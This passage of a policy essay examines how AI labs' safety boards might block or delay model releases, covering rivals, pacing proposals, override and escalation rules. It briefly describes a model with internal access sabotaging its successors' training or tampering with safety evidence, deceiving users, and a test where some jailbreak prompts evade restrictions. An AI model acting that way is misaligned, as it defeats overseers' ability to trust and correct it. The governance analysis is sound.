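Boeke could expect things to stay as they were if a group failed to agree. The same was true when the older students objected to the bounce house, because no rival student council could rent one instead. But while a lab holds back a model, other labs may release comparable ones, the lab's own staff may keep using the blocked model, and security teams have to manage without it.

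### The blocked model inside the lab

A block on release keeps a model away from outside users, but staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. That help can be large. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had from 2021 to 2025. If a blocked model speeds up this work, the lab's next and more capable model may still arrive on schedule. It could even arrive early, because the blocked model has no customers using the lab's computing power.

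How much this matters depends on the objection. If the seventh member fears that attackers will misuse the model, the lab's employees are a much smaller risk than the public. If she fears that the model deceives people, internal use could be more dangerous than public use. Anthropic warns in its policy that a model with wide access inside an AI company might sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety.

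OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both cover some internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards before it uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale internally, in case the model acts against its developers' intentions. When Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk of sabotage, or of automating AI research, than the models it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish a risk analysis, and the model may do research throughout that time.

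A board that blocks a release should also decide what staff may do with the model. It could allow tests and safety research but forbid staff to use the model to build its successor.

### Attackers and defenders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. If a lab blocks the release of a model with strong cyber skills, how much this hurts defenders depends on whether a rival already offers a similar model. If no other model has those skills, defenders lose less by waiting, since attackers have to wait too. If a rival's model is already helping attackers, defenders have weaker tools than they could have had for as long as the block lasts.

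A lab can withhold a model from the public and still give it to defenders. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because it was too good at finding software flaws, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A board member who objects to a general release can often accept a release to vetted security teams, so defenders lose much less than they would if the release were blocked entirely.

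### A careful lab and a hasty one

An example with two labs shows when a block helps. A careful lab has a model ready for release, and a hasty lab has a comparable one finished or on the way. The numbers are invented:

- Each month, 100 attackers look for a model to help them, and they all use whichever one on sale has the weakest safeguards.
- The careful lab's safeguards let 10 of them succeed, and the hasty lab's let 30. Each success does one unit of harm.
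- Ordinary users gain 4 units a month as long as at least one of the models is on sale.
- The careful lab needs three months to fix its safeguards, whether or not it sells the model in the meantime.

Net harm is the harm from attacks minus the gain to users. If the hasty lab's model is more than three months away, releasing the careful lab's model now does 30 units of harm and 12 of good over the three months, so net harm is 18. Blocking the release reduces net harm to zero. If the hasty lab's model is already on sale, attackers use that model and net harm is 78 whether or not the careful lab releases its own.

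| The hasty lab's model | Net harm if the careful lab releases now | Net harm if it blocks for three months | Effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three months away | 18 | 0 | Lowers net harm by 18 |
| One month away | 58 | 52 | Lowers net harm by 6 |
| Already on sale | 78 | 78 | Only moves customers |
| Already on sale, and extra income speeds up its successor | 78 | 108 | Raises net harm by 30 |

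The last row also assumes that the hasty lab earns more while the careful lab waits, and uses the money to release its next model a month earlier. That model does 30 units more net harm per month than the present one.

Even a lead of one month makes the block worth 6 units, so the board needs to know when a rival will catch up, not just that it eventually will. It also needs some idea of what the rival will do with the extra customers. If the hasty lab's model is a month away and the block has more than a 20% chance of speeding up its successor, the expected loss is greater than the 6 units.

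Real attackers don't all find the weakest model. Suppose the hasty lab's model is on sale, and 20 of the 100 attackers would try the careful lab's model if it were released. Blocking that release raises successful attacks from 26 to 30 a month if those 20 use the hasty lab's model instead, and lowers them to 24 if they give up.

### When both labs adopt the rule

Now suppose both labs have comparable models ready on the same day, and each needs three months to fix its safeguards. The table gives the net harm over those months.

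| | The hasty lab releases | The hasty lab blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **The careful lab releases** | 78 | 18 |
| **The careful lab blocks** | 78 | 0 |

Blocking the careful lab's release saves nothing while the hasty lab sells its model, but saves 18 units if the hasty lab holds back too. Blocking the hasty lab's release saves at least 60 units whatever the careful lab does. The rule therefore does the most good at the hasty lab, which is probably less willing to adopt it.

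Adopting the rule doesn't guarantee a block, since a board can miss the danger. If each board independently blocks its model nine times out of ten, expected net harm is about 9, still far below 78. But a third lab with the hasty lab's safeguards and no such rule would bring expected net harm back to 78, even if both other labs blocked their models.

A shared rule also reduces what a block costs each lab. Suppose customers spend $100 million a month and split it evenly between two labs when both models are on sale. A lab that blocks its release alone for three months loses $150 million. If both labs block, customers can't switch to the rival, and if they only postpone four-fifths of their spending, each lab loses $30 million. However, either lab could take in $300 million by releasing while the other waits, so each needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

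### How OpenAI's policy treats rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It sets three conditions:

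1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

In the two-lab example, once the hasty lab's model is on sale, these conditions would let the careful lab loosen its safeguards enough that 29 attackers in 100 succeed instead of 10. It would still be the more protective of the two, and the overall harm wouldn't change, because every attacker would be using the hasty lab's model. If the hasty lab later cut its figure to 5, the careful lab would have to do better than 5 under the third condition, but attackers could exploit its weaker safeguards until it did.

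In OpenAI's ordinary reviews, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when it judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. An adviser can therefore mention a rival's model at any review without OpenAI having to make the public acknowledgement it requires when it lowers its standards. In May 2026, the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but OpenAI has since begun to rewrite it.

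### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's old commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace to the first version of the policy, in 2023. That version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

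Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026 mainly because of the danger of pausing alone, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund report a second reason. The company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could have forced a pause or very costly safeguards. A consent board could create a similar incentive. If one alarming test result can give any member grounds for a block, managers have a reason to describe the result as mildly as they can.

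Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, described in an appendix to its current policy. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

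In the example, the careful lab's block does some good in roughly these two situations, when the lab has a clear lead and when its rival also holds back. But both commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research to the degree set out in the policy. An alarming cyber capability, like the one that worries the seventh member, would not trigger either. The evidence may also be hard to get, because labs keep their unfinished models secret. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one.

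Williams and Freund mainly object that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They warn that other companies may now weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return. And they argue that if the problem is that no lab can act alone, Anthropic should have pressed harder for regulation.

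The two-lab example doesn't account for signals, because it assumes that the hasty lab ignores what its rival does. If a public block had even a 10% chance of persuading the hasty lab or a regulator to hold the other model back, it would save 7.8 units on average, a benefit that a secret block would not have.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They add that leaving the promise in place and using the escape clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

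### "A rival will release it anyway"

A launch manager can make the same argument at a board meeting. When the seventh member explains why the tests leave a serious doubt about cyber capability, the manager can answer that a competitor will be selling the same capability by spring, so blocking the release would lose the lab its customers and protect nobody.

There is a good case for letting the board consider what rivals will do. Its aim is to avoid severe harm, and blocking a release does not help people who are then attacked with the help of a rival's model. Holacracy's third criterion already excludes concerns that exist without the proposal. A board that refused to discuss rivals might also block a release and so send attackers to a model with weaker safeguards, as in the example.

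Every lab can argue that its own release adds no danger if rivals go ahead. Suppose five labs have equally dangerous models, and attackers need only one. Each lab would be right that its release adds nothing if the other four release, but if all five act on that argument, together they create the whole danger. Under this reasoning, a lab in second place would never have a reason to block a release. The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to launch, and hard for the board to check if it concerns a model that the rival hasn't released.

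Holacracy's distinction between present facts and forecasts can apply to the reply about rivals as well as to the objection. If a rival's model is already on sale, the lab's testers can run the same simulated attack on it now. If the attack succeeds and the rival's safeguards are no better, the objection is much weaker. The board should still ask whether its own model would make the attack cheaper or easier.

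If a rival's comparable model is expected but not yet out, blocking the release still keeps the public safer until that model arrives. The board could block the release now and agree to reconsider as soon as a comparable model goes on sale. Anyone who uses the forecast to argue against a block should have to name the rival, the capability, the likely date and the evidence for each.

Some objections still stand when a rival's model is already available. If the seventh member has transcripts in which this model deceives its users, the board would have to fix the deception or explain why it is tolerable, whatever cyber skills the rival's model has.

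### Attempts to slow everyone at once

On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that labs could slow down together.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once, but said legal obstacles meant companies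 would need government support for some kinds of coordination. For instance, rivals that agree to hold back products may break competition law even if their motive is safety.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favourably. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

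Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. This restricts internal use that a block on release would still allow. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

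In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that, once rapid self-improvement starts, Claude models might take six more generations to reach a far more dangerous level of capability. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. Häggström wants the labs to stop, so no such wait would satisfy him, but his arithmetic is a fair criticism even if the goal is only more time to test. Amodei himself proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for each model.

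### What delays have cost

Recent delays have lasted only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its August statement. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, so investors didn't seem to mind. That is weak evidence about the cost of a block, because share prices move for many reasons and a company that postpones training can keep selling its existing models. Investors would probably react differently if a board stopped a finished product two days before launch. Amodei writes in the essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he doesn't say how much.

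A lab must keep paying its fixed costs while a release is blocked. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. A three-week block makes little difference to bills of that size, but a lab that expected frequent long blocks would have trouble paying them, though less if its rivals had to wait too.

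### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

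Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that in September the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Anthropic's interest in the proposals is a reason to check them carefully, but it doesn't make them bad. Each rule would affect competitors differently. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $100 million, so compulsory audits could protect the big labs. A required wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one would mainly affect the leaders, including Anthropic. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and Congress could do that by requiring audits only for the most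 capable models.

### Which measures would make a block cheaper

The tools requested in the employees' letter don't exist yet, so they wouldn't help a lab whose board blocks a release next month. Embedded evaluators could help sooner. They don't slow anyone down, but they could confirm that a rival is holding back its model, which a lab needs to know before it gives up sales by holding back its own.

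A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would make it harder for a rival to pull ahead during a lab's delay by using its own newest model to build the next one. But the rival could still sell that model in the meantime, so a lab that blocked a release would still lose customers.

A common, legally binding release standard would reduce that loss. In June, Amodei wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under such a law, a board that blocked a release could send its evidence to the regulator, which would test comparable models at other labs for the same problem. If they had it too, every lab would have to wait. In the two-lab example, that would cut the careful lab's loss from $150 million to $30 million and net harm from 78 to zero.

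It would do so only if the regulator could act within weeks and no comparable model was available from abroad. A US law wouldn't bind a Chinese lab, which could be the third lab in the example. The seventh member's objection would then protect the public until that lab caught up.

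## Rules between a veto and a majority vote

A lab can give the seventh member more power than one vote in seven without letting her block a model permanently. It could put a time limit on her objection, send the dispute to another body, let someone override her in writing, or restrict her grounds for objecting. It could also address her objection by releasing the model on narrower terms.

### A stop with a time limit

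A suspensive objection gives the objector time for an investigation but doesn't let her decide the outcome.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out a version for an imagined project in which the US government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It mainly concerns training runs, which any member of the technical staff could halt:

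1. The worried employee calls a designated colleague, who is the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff take turns at this job, and whoever holds it stays away from the model, in case the model has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within the hour, the employee sends a report justifying the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
3. If the threat seems credible, the case reaches the project's board and a senior government official a few hours later.
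4. If nobody has settled the matter by then, the board decides whether to resume training.

An employee could use this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause rather than impose one, but a dangerous model might do damage before anyone reviewed the request. A pause would need senior approval after the first hour, which she expects to limit abuse.

A release can usually wait longer than an hour, because the public doesn't have the model yet. How much longer depends on what extra testing would find. In the worked model of error rates, if any objection counts, the board holds back about 50 dangerous models and 496 acceptable ones in every 1,000. Suppose a month of further tests would expose all 50. Cutting the stop to a week would avoid three-quarters of the harm from false alarms, or 372 units if delaying one acceptable model for a month counts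 as one unit. If releasing a dangerous model counts as 99 units, the shorter stop is better only if a week of tests misses fewer than four of the 50.

The main weakness is that managers can stall until the time runs out, for example by taking ten days to hand over a transcript. A lab could prevent this by not counting the time the objector spends waiting for data.

The rule must also specify what happens when a pause runs out. Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval to extend a pause, which suggests that work otherwise resumes. But she also suggests requiring a supermajority to resume training. If a board of seven voted 4 to 3 to resume, it is unclear whether training would restart or stay paused. For a release decision, the safer default is to hold the model until someone accountable decides.

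### Sending the dispute to another body

Escalation moves the decision to people who did not propose the release. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical dissent. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and don't manage the employee. In her version, the dissenter could appeal and could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, though anonymity would be harder to keep on a board of seven.

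Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with the power to stop a lab. The supervisor's team would work inside the company with the same access as employees. Its concerns would go to a named senior person, then to the lab's board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power, the release of models above a stated capability level, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. The labs would pay into a shared fund so that no lab paid its own supervisors directly.

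Outside reviewers usually know less about a model than its developers do, and they depend on the lab for access. Many will have worked for a lab or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before a supervisor can work for a lab, though they accept that some dependence would remain.

Formal authority can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review found that the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. But a body that blocked a valuable release could face similar pressure, though a three-week delay would probably be easier to defend than the removal of a chief executive.

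A court could be the higher body. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that government have the power to block or deter the most dangerous releases. Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (2026) reports that in October the company told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block such releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's approach with an OpenAI proposal under which an evaluator could not block a deployment.

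### Overriding an objection

Under an override rule, an objection stands unless a set majority, or a named person, decides to release the model anyway.

If the safety board can override objections, the rule amounts to a voting threshold. On a board of seven, two objectors can block a release if an override takes six votes, but not if it takes five. A lone objector loses in both cases but still gets a delay and a written answer. In the worked example with a ratio of 99, requiring two objections to block a release did better unless the board could screen objections well.

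Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a larger majority for decisions that are harder to undo. The board she proposes could adopt a new testing method by simple majority, but would need a supermajority before the project used a new model internally. A lab could apply the same idea by requiring four of seven votes to offer a model on its own servers and six to publish the weights.

A lab could also let its company's directors override an objection. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a contract could let directors overturn an ethics board's decision by the same majority the board reached. Under consent, a single member can block the release, so there is no majority to match and the lab would have to choose a threshold, such as two-thirds of the directors. The paper also warns that a high threshold can bias a board towards inaction. That bias favours caution only if the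 vote is on whether to approve the release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on naming the people involved than on majorities. Before a decision takes effect, they want a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it, with the outcome added later. The public would see a summary naming the person who made the decision, including anyone who overrode a warning. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, which protects junior staff.

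Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a signature means little if the signer can't face consequences for it. But too much personal blame would lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The researchers therefore propose judging how the person decided rather than the outcome. After a serious failure, reviewers would check whether the person disclosed the evidence, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. Three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of review, and they admit that the theories they draw on don't establish that it would work.

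### A block on listed grounds

A lab could let members block a release only for reasons on a published list. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a veto over military uses of AI research. Its grounds include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and mass surveillance of political opponents.

Sahoo and colleagues give the example of a university committee of three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. The committee has 30 days to decide, and a veto needs five of the eight votes. A researcher whose work is vetoed can appeal, and the committee reviews every veto once a year. Sahoo and colleagues oppose giving one person a veto because personal bias or politics might sway that person. The same reason is an argument against the consent rule.

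They answer complaints about delay by saying that 30 to 60 days is short compared with a research project that lasts years. That reply is weaker for AI releases, because OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic has drafted a US bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release posing an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Neely notes that much depends on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". The seventh member's objection, "we cannot rule it out", would probably not persuade a judge, although a lab could accept it under its own rules.

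Any list can omit a serious danger. Deception, for example, might fall outside the three capability areas that OpenAI tracks. The lab could add an open category for other severe harms and require a second member's support to use it, but a member who objected alone under that category would still lose.

A list also settles whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, which Ziosi and colleagues leave open. A valid block on one ground stops the release however safe the model is otherwise. Some traditional risk management instead accepts a higher risk in one place if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. A lab could make such trades only through an override, where somebody has to defend them.

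### Releasing less

The lab can also meet an objection by offering the model to fewer people, or with some functions switched off. Ziosi and colleagues list gradual release, restricted access and hosting on the developer's servers among the options. After each change, the developer should assess the risk again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer should add safeguards or stop.

A narrow release can become a wide one without anyone deciding that it should. An objector might consent to a release to only 50 vetted security teams, and the model could have 5,000 customers within a few months. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a new safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, whenever the project gave a model access to more systems or data. A lab could also require one for each new group of users. Narrower terms won't satisfy a member whose objection applies to every user,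 such as an objection that the model deceives people.

### What a lab could adopt alone

| Design | What the lab can do alone | What needs others |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited stop | Write it into its safety framework | Nothing |
| Escalation | Send disputes to its directors | A contract for an outside body, a law for a court |
| Override | Set a majority and publish signed reasons | Nothing |
| Listed grounds | Publish a list | A law, if a judge is to enforce it |
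| Narrower release | Restrict users or functions | Nothing |

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask labs to first publish who holds each power. For each one, the lab should name a person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has never done either should say so. They would introduce binding stops on training and release only after enough labs had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't have to wait alone.

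A lab can usually cancel any rule it adopts on its own. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, making an internal board's decisions legally binding is very difficult, perhaps impossible. A contract can bind the company to an external board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is liability for breach of contract.

### One objection from filing to decision

The following rule combines the designs. It is an illustration, and the deadlines and test results are invented.

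1. **Filing.** The objector answers four questions in writing, about the capability, the gap in the tests, the possible harm and the evidence that would settle the matter. The release stops at once.
2. **Form check, one day.** A facilitator from outside the launch team checks only that all four answers are there.
3. **Integration, up to 14 days.** The board looks for a change that would resolve the objection. The clock pauses while the objector waits for data.
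4. **Outside review, up to seven days.** If she still objects, the case goes to three experts who did not propose the release and don't report to the chief executive. They reject the objection, uphold it, or set narrower terms that would meet it.
5. **Decision.** The lab follows the experts' ruling unless two-thirds of its directors vote to override it. In that case the chief executive signs written reasons before the launch.

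Without pauses, this takes at most 22 days, a little less than OpenAI's delay to GPT-6 Astra.

The seventh member objects that the model completed all but the last step of a simulated attack before running out of time. She asks for ten more attempts, each with twice as much time. The facilitator accepts the objection, and by day 9 the model has completed the attack in two of the ten attempts. Her colleagues now offer to block cyber requests from the public and give the full version only to vetted security teams.

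She isn't satisfied, because she thinks cleverly worded prompts will get past the restriction. On day 15 the case goes to the experts, who try 200 such prompts and find that 14 work. They let the vetted teams have the model at once, but the public has to wait until no more than one prompt in 200 works. The lab releases the model on those terms on day 21.

If the model had failed all ten attempts, she might have withdrawn her objection on day 9, and the original release would have gone ahead. If the chief executive had still wanted a full public launch on day 21, five of the lab's seven directors would have had to vote for it.

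### A frivolous objection

Another member, who dislikes the head of product, objects that the model tells bad jokes. The facilitator returns the objection the same day because the member has not named a severe harm.

The next day he claims that the model might help with biological weapons when asked in other languages, since the testers used only English. He has no particular reason to suspect this, but he has given all four answers, so the facilitator has to accept the objection. The testers repeat the work in five languages over four days and find no difference. He then asks for five more languages.

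Under the rule so far, he could keep this up until the integration period ended. The lab could avoid most of that delay by letting the other six members send a case to the experts early. They would vote only on the timing, not on whether his objection counts, and the experts could return a case that needed more work. If the experts reject this one within two days, he has delayed the release by about a week. The lab also has test results in five more languages, which are useful whatever his motive was.

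### A sound objection that the lab cannot publish

Suppose instead that a member finds a transcript in which the model discovers an unknown flaw in hospital software. Publishing the transcript would show attackers where to look. The board, the facilitator and the outside experts can read it in a secure room, so the procedure works as before. The lab warns the software's maker and stops ordinary users from using the model to search for such flaws, and the objector consents on day 12.

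The public summary could report that someone objected on cyber grounds, that the release was delayed by 12 days and that the lab then narrowed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a lab withhold the contents of a record but not its existence, and the lab would have to state why it was withholding anything and for how long. In this case, the lab could withhold the contents until hospitals had installed the repair.

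Secrecy is a bigger problem if the lab overrides the objection. Outsiders would know who made the decision but not whether the reasons were good. The experts could announce whether they had agreed with the override, without revealing the flaw.

### How people could game the rules

| Design | Managers could | Objectors could | A possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited stop | Withhold data until time runs out | File one objection after another | Pause the clock for missing data; require new evidence for a repeat |
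| Escalation | Choose friendly experts | Refuse every compromise, hoping for sympathetic experts | Let independent directors appoint the experts; show the experts every offer |
| Override | Sign the same stock reasons each time | Object to anything risky and leave the blame to others | Require an answer to the specific objection; record which objections later tests confirm |
| Listed grounds | Write a list that no model will ever meet | Stretch a listed ground to cover another quarrel | Have directors approve the list before testing starts |
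| Narrower release | Propose an extreme launch, then "retreat" to the one they wanted | Demand terms that leave no users | Require fresh approval for wider access; ask what evidence would justify it |

An objector might also drop her objection in exchange for something unrelated, such as a bigger budget for her team. This would be easier to spot if the record listed the harm she named next to the change that satisfied her. The record needs to exist before the decision because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, managers could log a challenge afterwards to show that they had listened.

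### What the records should show

Outsiders can't judge most of this today. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. A lab that wanted to show that its rule worked could publish four kinds of record:

- **Objections filed.** In the worked model, more than half of all releases draw at least one objection. Twenty releases in a row without any could mean that the models were very safe or that the members were afraid to speak.
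- **Proposals changed.** Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. The record should also show whether the objector accepted the change, since a lab could easily add up cosmetic ones.
- **Overrides.** Each entry needs a name, the reasons and the outside experts' opinion.
- **Later outcomes.** The lab should keep testing both the models it released and those it held back, to learn whether the capability that worried the objector was really there.

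It would take too long to learn which rule is better from disasters alone. Suppose a lab releases 12 models a year, 5% of them would be dangerous, and majority voting misses half of those. The lab would then release a dangerous model about once every three years. It would still have roughly a 5% chance of releasing none in ten years, so ten years without one under a new rule would be barely convincing evidence that the new rule was better.

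The board could learn faster by taking a straw vote whenever someone objects, to find out whether a majority would have approved the release at that point. In the worked model, a majority would have approved about six of the 12 releases a year despite an objection, and further tests on those six would show how often the objector was right.
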